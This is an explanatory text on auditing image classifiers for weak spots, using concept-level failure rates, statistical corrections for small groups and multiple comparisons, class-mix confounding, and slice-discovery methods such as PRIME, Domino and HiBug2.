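Cross-validation gives every training image a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The developer divides the training set into, say, ten equal parts, or folds, and trains ten classifiers, each with a different fold left out. Each classifier then labels the images in its left-out fold. The failures among these out-of-fold predictions can replace ordinary training failures in the CFR's formula.

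This keeps the advantages of a large labelled set. If each classifier were as accurate on its unseen fold as Mehra and colleagues' ResNet-18 is on test images, the 50,000 images would yield about 2,280 failures, nine times as many as in the example. Wrong labels would also be easier to spot, because no model could have memorised the labels in its unseen fold. Northcutt and colleagues used out-of-fold predictions in this way to look for label errors in test sets.

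The main drawback is computation time. Mehra and colleagues needed eight hours to train a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Ten such networks, each trained on 90% of the images, would take about 72 hours, and larger networks would take longer. The failures also come from ten other classifiers, not the one the developer plans to use. If a weakness is caused by a shortage of images of dogs in snow, all ten will probably share it. But a quirk of the final classifier's training run may not show up in them, and because they train on less data, they may fail on rare concepts more often than the final classifier does.

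### Loss and learning speed

A third approach keeps the training images but scores each one more finely than right or wrong. One option is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For one image, this is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the image's label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.05. The classifier is right in both cases, but the second image is harder for it. Averaging the loss over all images tagged "snow" therefore uses information from every image, even if the classifier fails on none of them.

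The calculation needs only one run over the training set, but the average is very sensitive to bad labels. If the classifier gives a mislabelled image's incorrect label a probability of 0.001, the loss for that image is 6.9, almost as much as the total for 700 images with a loss of 0.01 each. A concept with one such image could look like a serious weakness. Using the median instead would reduce this effect.

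Another option is to record how early the classifier learned each image. Mehra and colleagues use the area under the margin. The margin is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class, and the score is its average over all epochs, or passes through the training set. Here is an invented example with two classes and four epochs:

| Image | Probability of the label "dog" after each epoch | Average margin |
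|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Dog in snow | 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.125 |
| Wolf mislabelled as a dog | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | −0.50 |

After the last epoch, the classifier predicts "dog" for all three images, so none of them counts as a failure. The average margin still separates the dog in the snow, which the classifier learned late, from the dog on grass. A related measure, the forgetting score, counts how often the classifier goes from classifying an image correctly to misclassifying it during training.

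In the table, the mislabelled wolf has the lowest score. A low margin can mean that an image is difficult or that it is mislabelled, and Mehra and colleagues filter out the images most likely to be mislabelled before they use the scores to choose training data. For a concept-level rate, a person would still have to check whether the lowest-scoring images are difficult or mislabelled.

Both measures also need a record of the classifier's predictions throughout training. Without one, the developer would have to train the classifier again. Mehra and colleagues avoid this by training a single linear layer on CLIP's concept similarities, which takes seven minutes on ImageNet. But the layer's margins show which images are hard for that layer, and the classifier under test may have trouble with different ones.

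## When is a high rate more than chance or a hard class?

A high failure rate for "sled" may be a coincidence, especially if only a few images carry the tag. It may also be high because most sled pictures show huskies, and the classifier does badly on huskies with or without a sled. The CFR formula doesn't correct for either problem. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues don't describe a minimum number of images, so a concept that reached the top ten for only one training image would have a CFR of either 0% or 100%.

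Standard statistical methods can handle much of this. Most recent work on them concerns language models and medical software, but the calculations apply to any record of right and wrong answers.

### Small groups

Take an invented classifier that fails on 10% of all images and on 12 of the 30 images tagged "sled". The observed rate for sleds is 40%, but another 30 sled pictures would probably give a different figure. A confidence interval is a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For small groups, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

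$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\ \pm\ \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of images, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p=0.4$ and $n=30$, the formula gives 0.411 ± 0.165, or about 25% to 58%. This range is wide, but all of it lies above the overall rate of 10%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) derives the formula for the Wilson interval. If the underlying rate is $p$, the observed rate has a standard error (its typical distance from $p$) of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The interval contains every $p$ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, and its two ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation.

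The more familiar textbook interval uses the observed rate inside the square root. For 12 failures in 30 this makes little difference (22% to 58%). But if a concept has no failures, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to 0% alone, which would mean the classifier never fails on such images. This matters for training sets with few failures. For a concept with 100 images, the Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7% with no failures and 0.2% to 5.4% with one. These ranges overlap so much that a CFR of 1% is little evidence that the classifier is weaker on that concept than on one with a CFR of zero.

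Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with known underlying rates. With 100 test items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval stayed close to its target even for much smaller samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results. The formula assumes that the images are independent, and thirty photographs of the same sled on the same afternoon provide much less information than thirty independent images.

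Intervals don't solve the problem of ranking. If a developer sorts thousands of concepts by their raw failure rates, the top of the list will be full of concepts with only a few images, because their rates vary most by chance. Shrinkage pulls each rate towards the average, and it pulls harder when there are fewer images. One way to do this is to add imaginary images that fail at the average rate:

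$$\text{shrunken rate}=\frac{k+m\,p_0}{n+m}$$

Here $k$ is the number of failures among the concept's $n$ images, $p_0$ is the average rate, and $m$ is the number of imaginary images, or what the prior is "worth". With an average of 10% and a prior worth 50 images, the developer adds 50 images and five failures to every concept. Here are three invented concepts:

| Concept | Failures / images | Raw rate | Shrunken rate |
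|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 3 / 5 | 60% | 15% |
| sled | 12 / 30 | 40% | 21% |
| ice | 120 / 300 | 40% | 36% |

"Lantern" falls from first place to last. "Sled" and "ice" have the same raw rate, but "ice" has much more evidence, so its rate changes less.

The size of the prior should depend on how much the underlying rates really differ. If they differ a lot, an unusual rate is plausible and needs little correction. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give the weight on a group's own rate as

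$$\gamma=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the underlying rates between groups and $d$ is the variance of the group's observed rate due to sampling. A prior worth 50 images corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points between concepts. "Sled" then gets a weight of 0.375, and 0.375 × 40% + 0.625 × 10% gives the same 21%.

Kawano and colleagues tried this on a language model whose true accuracy they knew for 34 types of task. With about 27 answers per type, the raw rates were typically off by 8.2 percentage points. Shrinking them towards a common average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used earlier models' results on the same questions and shrank related types of task towards each other. For concepts, a developer could use the failure rates of the classifier's previous version, or shrink "snowbank" towards "snow".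 Plain shrinkage may help more with concepts than it did here, since some concepts have one image and others have thousands.

### Thousands of comparisons

Twelve failures in 30 images would be strong evidence if the developer had suspected sleds from the start, but it is weaker evidence if "sled" is the worst of 5,000 concepts.

A p-value measures how surprising a count would be if the tag had nothing to do with the failures. With an overall failure rate of 10%, a random group of 30 images has 12 or more failures about once in 65,000 tries, so the p-value for "sled" is about 0.000015. A conventional test flags anything below 0.05. If none of the 5,000 concepts is related to failure, a test at this level will still flag about 250 of them. (The number is lower for small groups because failures come in whole numbers. If every concept had 30 images, the test would flag those with seven or more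 failures. That would be about 130 concepts, each with an apparent failure rate of at least 23%.)

False alarms are likely even with far fewer than 5,000 tests. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) puts the chance of at least one false alarm at over 64% for 20 independent tests and over 99% for 100. Yang and colleagues tested 26 slices of text data at the 5% level, apparently without correcting for multiple tests, and found seven with significantly low accuracy. About one false alarm would be expected from that many tests. Most of the seven are probably real, since five are also significant at the 1% level.

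Combinations of tags make the problem much worse. A set of 100 tags has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 sets of four. With the single tags, that is about 4.1 million candidates per class. If all of them had enough images to test, about 204,000 would pass at the 5% level by chance.

The strictest remedy is to limit the chance of even one false alarm. *meval*, a toolbox for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction for this. With 5,000 concepts, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001, and the p-value for "sled" is slightly above that.

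Such strictness is often unnecessary, because a developer with a list of 100 suspicious concepts can tolerate a few that turn out to be nothing. False-discovery control limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged concepts. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The developer chooses an acceptable share $q$, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank $r$ for which

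$$p_{(r)}\le\frac{r}{m}\,q$$

The first $r$ concepts are then the findings. With 5,000 concepts and $q$ = 5%, the limit is 0.00001 for the smallest p-value, 0.00002 for the second and 0.001 for the hundredth. "Sled" would now pass if at least one other concept had a smaller p-value.

Suppose that 200 of the 5,000 concepts really have raised failure rates and that an uncorrected test at the 5% level detects 150 of them. The test will also flag about 240 of the other 4,800, so about 62% of the flagged concepts will be false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would keep that share to about 5% on average, but it would also detect fewer of the 200.

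*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the classical proof of the guarantee requires a form of positive dependence between the tests. "Snow" and "snowbank" share many images, so their results should rise and fall together. But CLIP's ranking gives every image exactly ten tags, so one concept can gain an image only if another loses it, which could create negative dependence. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the procedure to 26 subgroups that don't overlap and compares them with a known reference value, whereas concept groups overlap and the developer has to estimate the average rate from the same images.

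Shuffling is an alternative that takes the overlaps into account. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, studied properties of questions that a language model gets wrong. In one test, they shuffled the failures among the questions but not the properties, so any remaining link between the two was a coincidence. They recorded the largest gap in failure rates after each shuffle, and counted a gap in the unshuffled data only if it was larger than nearly all of these. Small groups tend to produce the largest gaps by chance, so when group sizes vary widely, it makes sense to divide each gap by its standard error first, as Sutariya and Petersen do in their shuffling test.

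Repantis and colleagues also checked the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on shuffled data, which has no real patterns to find. With $q$ set to 10%, the procedure still reported at least one pattern in 4.6% to 6.6% of 50,000 runs, depending on the dataset. That is reassuring, although they tested at most 41 properties at a time.

### Minimum group sizes and fresh images

A minimum group size removes the concepts most likely to mislead and reduces the number of tests. In one experiment, Rezaei and colleagues required at least 30 images and a drop in accuracy of at least 30 percentage points. In a class with a failure rate of 18%, a random group of 30 images would meet this standard about once in 15,000 tries. If all 4.1 million combinations had 30 images, about 270 would still qualify by chance. The real number should be far smaller, because most combinations of four tags occur on few images or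 none.

The comparison also needs enough images without the concept. Repantis and colleagues dropped one property because it applied to 141 of 150 questions, which left only nine for comparison. The tag "animal" would have the same problem in a collection of animal photographs.

Any minimum group size excludes rare concepts, and the classifier may well be weakest on these. Lowering the minimum doesn't help much. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a paper on clinical models, reports that the chance of detecting a real difference falls sharply as subgroups become narrower. It also warns against taking a significant result in a very small subgroup at face value. Another clinical paper, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), recommends checking whether the overall pattern holds as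 the smallest groups are removed.

The most convincing check is to measure the concept's failure rate on labelled images that played no part in choosing it. The worst concept on a list of thousands usually owes some of its high rate to luck, which won't carry over to new images. Repantis and colleagues saw a clear case of this on a benchmark of questions about long documents. Of 34 properties, 20 had a gap in failure rates of at least 10 percentage points. Only one of those gaps was statistically significant before the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and none was afterward. The gap that was significant before correction shrank from 36 points in the first set of questions to 5 points in the second.

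Confirmation also involves far fewer tests. If a developer tests 20 suspicious concepts on fresh images, each at the 5% level, chance alone will confirm, on average, at most one of them.

A smaller difference from the average failure rate takes more images to confirm. Suppose the average is 10%. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a concept's rate is higher, a developer needs about 70 fresh images with that concept if its true rate is 20%, and about 250 if it is 15%. If the concept appears in one image in 100, the developer has to search about 7,000 or 25,000 images to find that many. The tagging is automatic, though, so people need to label only the images tagged with the concept.

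When an audit uses too few images, failing to confirm a gap is only weak evidence that there is none. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with 55 to 80 examples in each of the two sets. Their method confirmed a real gap of 15 percentage points in less than 10% of simulations. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the gap was 36 to 47 points.

### Hard classes

None of these checks can tell a difficult concept from a difficult class. Imagine a classifier that fails on 20% of wolves and 5% of foxes, whether or not there is snow. Most of the wolf pictures happen to show snow, and most of the fox pictures don't:

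| | Wolves | Foxes | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 180 of 900 fail (20%) | 5 of 100 fail (5%) | 185 of 1,000 fail (18.5%) |
| No snow | 20 of 100 fail (20%) | 45 of 900 fail (5%) | 65 of 1,000 fail (6.5%) |

Snow makes no difference within either class, but the pooled failure rate is almost three times as high with snow as without it. The gap is real. It would pass any of the tests above and appear again in new images with the same mix of animals. But it arises because the classifier fails more often on wolves, and wolves make up a larger share of the images with snow.

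Sutariya and Petersen found something similar in a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, mainly because malignant lesions were more common in some groups. They found no significant differences in the chance that the model gives a malignant lesion a higher score than a benign one, a measure that doesn't depend on how common malignant lesions are.

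In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model can perform differently on two groups because the groups differ in how common each label is. Their remedies include comparing only cases with the same label and reweighting the groups so that they have the same mix of labels. If wolves and foxes each count for half of each group, the failure rate is 12.5% both with and without snow.

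A quicker check is to compare a concept's failures with the number expected from its class mix. In the example, 900 wolves at a 20% failure rate and 100 foxes at 5% give 185 expected failures among the snow pictures, which is also the number observed. A concept deserves attention if it has clearly more failures than expected.

Pooling can also hide a real effect. A classifier that relies on the background in Waterbirds could produce results like these (the numbers are invented):

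| | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25 of 500 fail (5%) | 175 of 500 fail (35%) | 200 of 1,000 fail (20%) |
| No water | 175 of 500 fail (35%) | 25 of 500 fail (5%) | 200 of 1,000 fail (20%) |

The pooled rate is 20% in both rows, although water changes the failure rate by 30 percentage points in each class, in opposite directions. The check against expected failures also does not detect this, because both classes average a 20% failure rate. Rezaei and colleagues cite this kind of reversal as their reason for analysing tags one class at a time.

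### Pooled rates, class-wise rates and regression

The CFR is a pooled rate. In the examples, it would be 18.5% for "snow", which has no effect, and 20% for "water", which has a large one. Someone using it to diagnose a classifier could therefore suspect a concept that has no effect or overlook one that does.

Pooling is easier to defend when the goal is to predict failures. Snow is a valid warning sign in the first example because a picture with snow probably shows a wolf. A pooled rate also applies directly to a new image, whereas a class-wise rate requires the true class, which is unknown. A developer could instead use the predicted class and record, for example, how often the classifier is wrong when it predicts "landbird" for an image tagged "water".

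Class-wise rates also bring back the problem of small counts. If 1,000 ImageNet pictures carry a tag and they are spread evenly over 200 classes, there are only five per class. Regression helps here because it combines the comparisons from all the classes. In its simplest form, the model is

$$y_i=a_{\text{class}(i)}+b\,x_i+e_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the classifier fails on image $i$ and 0 otherwise, $x_i$ is 1 if the image has the tag and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Each class has its own baseline $a$, and $b$ is the difference that the concept makes within classes.

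For the wolves and foxes, a regression without class baselines gives $b$ = 12 percentage points, the gap between 18.5% and 6.5%. With baselines, it gives 20% for wolves, 5% for foxes and zero for $b$. For the birds, a single $b$ is also zero, since the two opposite effects cancel. The developer has to let $b$ differ between classes, and then it is −30 points for waterbirds and +30 points for landbirds. (Logistic regression, a common alternative, models the odds of failure instead, which keeps the predicted rates between 0% and 100%.)

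With hundreds of classes, a separate $b$ for each would again be estimated from only a handful of images, so shrinking the class-specific values towards their average is a reasonable compromise. The model can also include several concepts at once, such as snow and collars, but it can't reliably separate the effects of two tags that nearly always appear together.

Comparing images within classes removes only the effect of the class mix. Pfohl and colleagues point out that cases with the same label can also look different from one group to another. If photographers stand farther away when there is snow, the wolves in those pictures will be smaller, and a higher failure rate for "snow" within the wolf class may be due to the wolves' size.

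Some tags name the class. If nearly all wolf pictures and few others carry the tag "wolf", its CFR will be close to the failure rate for wolves, which the developer already knows from the class accuracy. The tags "grey wolf" and "canine" may add little more. CLIP's top ten can easily include several such names, so a list of the concepts with the highest CFRs may be largely a list of the hardest classes. In a regression with class baselines, a tag that every wolf picture carries adds nothing to the comparison within that class, because there are no wolf pictures without it. If a few wolf pictures lack the tag, they are worth checking, since the wolves in them may be partly hidden or otherwise unusual.

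## Which weak spots have been found this way?

Rezaei and colleagues used PRIME, which compares images only within a class, to look for failure modes. A failure mode is a group of images that a person can describe and on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest of the class. One of their classifiers recognised 81.96% of foxes overall but only 47.83% of foxes standing in dry grass.

Most earlier methods instead grouped the failures first and then looked for words to describe each group. This can reveal weaknesses that no tag covers, but the descriptions are often wrong.

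### How PRIME searches

For each class, PRIME tries every combination of up to four tags and collects the images that have all the tags in it. Let $A(S)$ be the classifier's accuracy on the images with every tag in the combination $S$, and $A_c$ its accuracy on the whole class. The combination is a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

1. It covers at least $s$ images.
2. Accuracy is at least $a$ lower than for the class: $A(S)\le A_c-a$.
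3. No tag is redundant. Dropping any tag $t$ gives a group with an accuracy at least $b$ higher: $A(S\setminus t)\ge A(S)+b$.

For Living17, the dataset of 17 kinds of animal, Rezaei and colleagues set $s$ to 30 images and $a$ to 30 percentage points. They set $b$ to 10 points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

The third condition keeps descriptions short. The classifier was right on 49% of wolves tagged "den", 55% of those tagged "hide" and 22% of those with both tags. Dropping either tag raises the accuracy by much more than 10 points, so both belong in the description. If every wolf in a den also had the tag "animal", adding that tag would not change the accuracy, and PRIME would reject the longer combination. But the condition is a weak filter for small groups. With 30 images and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 9 points, so a difference of 2.5 points could easily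 be due to chance.

The search took under five minutes for all 88,400 images, since once the images have tags the rest is counting. Of the 132 failure modes, 36 have one tag, 68 have two, 24 have three and four have four. (Rezaei and colleagues also describe a faster search that keeps only the most harmful tags at each step, but it misses some failure modes.)

### Foxes, wolves and cats

Here are some of the weak spots in Living17:

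| Class | Accuracy on the class | Images | Accuracy on these images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 82.0% | standing in dry grass | 47.8% |
| Fox | 82.0% | in a zoo, with something white | 35.3% |
| Wolf | 83.7% | night | 44.4% |
| Wolf | 83.7% | den, hide | 22.2% |
| Cat | 89.6% | zoo | 50.0% |
| Cat | 89.6% | Bengal tiger, walk | 28.6% |

Most of the descriptions name a setting or something the animal is doing. Unlike a broad factor such as "unusual background", they are specific enough for a developer to look for more such pictures.

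Some of the errors in the cat class could be labeling mistakes. The class is supposed to contain only domestic cats, so a picture tagged "zoo" or "Bengal tiger" may well show a tiger with the wrong label, and the classifier's answer could be correct even though it was counted as an error. Some findings also overlap. "Tiger, walk" and "Bengal tiger, walk" both have an accuracy of 28.57%, probably because they cover the same photographs, so there must be fewer than 132 separate weaknesses.

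PRIME also recovered biases that were known in advance. Rezaei and colleagues trained a classifier to tell young faces from old ones, and deliberately biased it towards young women and old men. It was right on 80% of young people, but on only 32% of those with a beard and 36% of young men in sunglasses. On Waterbirds, which Konforti and colleagues also used for CB-SLICE, the Waterbirds classifier recognised 87% of landbirds but 63% of those tagged "black" and "sea". It recognised only 33% of waterbirds, and 10% when the picture contained wood. Both Waterbirds drops are smaller than the 30 points that Rezaei and colleagues give as their threshold for that dataset, so they may have used a looser setting for the published lists.

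### Why single concepts can miss a weakness

A concept-level failure rate looks at one tag at a time. To see what this can miss, Rezaei and colleagues took a failure mode for apes with three tags and measured the accuracy on unseen images:

| Tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| hang | 70.09% |
| branch | 69.23% |
| black | 73.21% |
| hang, branch | 56.33% |
| hang, black | 56.25% |
| branch, black | 54.67% |
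| hang, branch, black | 41.18% |

On the images that PRIME searched, accuracy for apes as a whole was 86.23%. Accuracy is therefore lower on images with each single tag, but the drop is much smaller than on images with all three tags.

The last figure is less certain than it looks. An accuracy of 41.18% is 7 in 17, so the group may contain as few as 17 images. The 95% Wilson interval would then run from 22% to 64%, which includes the accuracies for all three pairs. Averages over many failure modes are better evidence. For every failure mode with three tags, Rezaei and colleagues compared the drop in accuracy on unseen images with the drops for its pairs and its single tags:

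| Dataset | One of the tags | Two of the tags | All three tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 8.2 points | 17.1 points | 26.8 points |
| Entity13 (13 broad classes, such as "wheeled vehicle") | 14.9 points | 25.3 points | 34.8 points |
| CelebA (young and old faces) | 9.0 points | 16.8 points | 23.3 points |
| Waterbirds | 7.2 points | 14.4 points | 23.4 points |

A single tag shows only 30% to 43% of the full drop, so these tags could easily end up in the middle of a list sorted by concept-level failure rate.

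The table covers only combinations that PRIME picked because all three tags mattered, so it shows how much a single-concept rate can miss, but not how much it usually misses. In Living17, 36 of the 132 failure modes had only one tag. Some of those with more tags, such as "den, hide", contain a tag that is a failure mode by itself, so a list of single concepts would at least have pointed a developer to the images of dens.

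### Grouping the failures first

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a well-known method that starts from the failures. It needs no tags. The first step is to turn every labelled image into a CLIP embedding. The second is to sort the images into clusters with a mixture model, a statistical model that treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. Each cluster has its own typical region of CLIP's space, its own mix of labels and its own mix of predictions. The method chooses the clusters that make this quantity as large as possible:

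$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i\mid j)\,P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the embedding, label and predicted class of image $i$, and $P(j)$ is the share of images in cluster $j$. If $\gamma$ is zero, the clustering depends only on the images' appearance. A larger $\gamma$ favors clusters in which the classifier makes the same mistake on every image. For example, a cluster might contain similar-looking images labeled "dog" that the classifier predicts as "wolf". Domino returns the clusters in which labels and predictions differ most.

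In the third step, Domino names the cluster. It averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. For dogs in the snow, subtracting the average dog embedding should leave something close to "snow". Domino then picks the phrase that best matches the result, out of a list of thousands.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems in which they already knew the weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some problems the slice was rare in the training data, and in others it had many wrong labels or broke a pattern that the classifier relied on. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the slice's name or a synonym ranked first among Domino's suggested descriptions in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of problem, and in the top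 ten in 49% to 57%.

Clustering was unnecessary for one type of slice, those that broke a pattern. For these, dividing the images by label and predicted class worked better than Domino's mixture model. This makes sense because if nearly all misclassified waterbirds are on land, listing the misclassified waterbirds is enough to find the slice.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried clustering with the classifier's own internal representation. For trained classifiers on photographs, this did nearly 15 points worse than using CLIP's embeddings. The gap was much smaller for slices that broke a pattern, presumably because a classifier that relies on the background has to represent it. This is another reason to be cautious about the CFR's aligner, which uses the classifier's representation to tag new images.

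### Do people draw the right conclusion from a cluster?

Finding a planted slice is easier than telling a developer something true about a classifier whose weaknesses nobody knows. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use clusters to describe such unknown weaknesses correctly. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they produced four groups of images with Domino, four by picking failures at random, and four with PlaneSpot, a similar method that clusters the network's own representation together with its confidence.

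Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of the 60 groups, 20 images at a time, without knowing how the groups were made. For each group, they described where they thought the network did badly and marked the images that fitted their description. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues then checked the 136 descriptions for which they could find enough other matching photographs. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

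| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random failures was statistically significant. About a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino were still wrong, and so were half of those based on PlaneSpot.

Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for Domino and PlaneSpot overall. The correlation between the number of fitting images and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Earlier papers, however, had often treated a group with an obvious theme as a success in itself.

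Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the methods select for failures. Suppose that 200 photographs show dogs in the snow and that a classifier fails on 20 of them, the same 10% as for other dogs. A method that looks for clusters full of failures could return 15 of those 20 along with five correctly classified ones. Every picture in the cluster would show a dog in the snow and the classifier would fail on 75% of them, which makes snow look like a problem even though it has no effect on the failure rate.

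A concept-level failure rate avoids this mistake because the denominator includes every image with the tag, whether or not the classifier fails on it.

The students also disagreed with one another when describing the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, which take more interpretation than tags do. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups, and each gave a different one for 30%.

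Yang and colleagues conclude from the study that clusters can suggest a hypothesis, but someone has to test it on the complete slice. Their tool, SemSlicer, does this for text. The user types a criterion such as "Muslim", a language model turns it into a yes-or-no question, and a smaller language model answers the question for every text in the dataset. This costs about $1.70 for 6,000 texts, compared with their estimate of $432 for crowd workers. In their test on 26 slices, SemSlicer identified all seven that had significantly low accuracy and added one false alarm, even though its labels had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 71.6%.

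Choosing the criterion can be harder than applying it. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that only contained a gendered pronoun. The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, and a second run with "power imbalance" as the criterion worked much better. The same problem could arise with images if a developer settles for the nearest available tag.

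### Is closeness in CLIP's space a good guide?

Rezaei and colleagues give another reason why clusters may be hard to describe. Two images can share many nameable attributes and still lie far apart in CLIP's space. They tested this on CelebA, whose celebrity faces have human labels for 40 attributes. If two faces shared at least five attributes, there was still a 34% chance that they were farther apart than two faces picked at random. With seven shared attributes the chance was 25%. (It would be 50% if attributes had nothing to do with distance.)

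They also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen faces. On average, only 3.6 attributes were common to at least 70% of the neighbours. Yet a typical face shared the same 7.6 attributes with 50 others in the dataset. On a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes, the corresponding figures were 2.5 and 12.3. If a classifier fails on a particular combination of attributes, a cluster of neighbouring images will therefore tend to miss some images with that combination and include some without it.

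This criticism of clustering by distance is fair but limited. Sharing five attributes out of 40 is a weak resemblance, since many celebrities are young, smiling and beardless. Distance was a better guide when the resemblance was closer. Birds that shared at least 24 attributes were farther apart than a random pair only 12% of the time. Domino also uses labels and predictions as well as distance. The evidence doesn't apply directly to the CFR, which compares images with words rather than with each other.

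The descriptions look worse. When Rezaei and colleagues ran Domino on Living17, it gave groups of foxes plausible descriptions such as "a photo of the desert" and "a photo of the arctic", but also "a photo of oil shale" and "a photo of the titanic sinking". It described one group of cats as "the tehsil leader", a local official in South Asia.

Rezaei and colleagues used CLIP to compare the descriptions more systematically. They measured how similar each description was to the images in its group, how much that similarity varied, and whether those images matched the description better than other images of the same class did. PRIME did better than Domino on all three measures.

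These scores are less informative than they seem. PRIME groups images by their tags and then describes each group with the same tags, so a good match is almost guaranteed. PRIME's descriptions also include the class name, as in "a photo of ape black branch", while many of Domino's don't. This difference alone could raise PRIME's average similarity, though it should matter less for the third measure, where all the images belong to the same class. Most importantly, a description can fit its images perfectly even if the classifier has no trouble with other images like them. Johnson and colleagues found this problem with people's descriptions.

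CLIP may also have biased a second comparison, in which Rezaei and colleagues checked whether the failure modes carried over to unseen images. PRIME's carried over better than Domino's. For PRIME, they collected unseen images with the right tags and also tested some failure modes on generated images. For Domino, they collected the images that CLIP rated closest to the description. But CLIP tends to pick pictures that are easy to classify. Johnson and colleagues noticed this when they searched for "a photo of broccoli": their network recognised the broccoli in 88% of the top 100 results, compared with 58% of all broccoli photographs. The same happened with airplanes, trains and giraffes, though not with skis. A real weakness found by Domino could therefore look milder than it is.

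### What clustering can find

Clustering doesn't require anyone to think of the concept beforehand, an advantage it would keep even if tags improved. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray, and some classifiers learned to rely on the tube. They often missed collapsed lungs in patients who hadn't yet been treated, when a diagnosis matters most. Hospital records may not mention whether there is a drain, and a general tagging model may have no tag for one, but a radiologist could still examine a cluster of missed cases.

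The approach also works on data without visual concepts, such as brain recordings. It needs a good embedding, and for those recordings Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own on recordings paired with medical reports. They warn that a developer who relies on such a tool may feel safe while the classifier fails on slices the tool missed.

More recent tests suggest that Domino's weaknesses aren't inherent in clustering. *GH-ESD* compared several methods by taking the ten images most typical of each discovered slice and counting how many belonged to the true slice. On Waterbirds, Domino got all ten right. On a harder set of photographs, with six categories in six settings such as grass and dim light, it got only 24% to 27% right. FACTS, another clustering method, first exaggerates the classifier's reliance on shortcuts so that images that break the pattern stand out more. It scored 56% to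 62% on the same photographs. GH-ESD, which starts from descriptions, scored 64% to 69%. The two clustering methods' scores were much further apart than those of FACTS and GH-ESD.

### Hundreds of weak spots in bears

HiBug2, like PRIME, tags the images before searching for weak spots. Chen and colleagues used it on five kinds of bear from ImageNet, including teddy bears. They looked for slices, or groups of images sharing three attribute values, on which accuracy was at least 20 points below the overall figure. Adding a condition to a slice can never increase the number of images in it, so once a slice falls below ten images, HiBug2 can skip everything that would narrow it further. For combinations of four attributes, this and some other shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking every possible slice.

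HiBug2 found 1,086 weak slices for a ResNet-18 that Chen and colleagues had trained on 500 images per class. It found 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, both used as classifiers without further training. The ResNet-18 often mistook white teddy bears for polar bears when the teddy bears weren't holding anything. BLIP had trouble with black bears whose fur looked brown, and tended to call black bears sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

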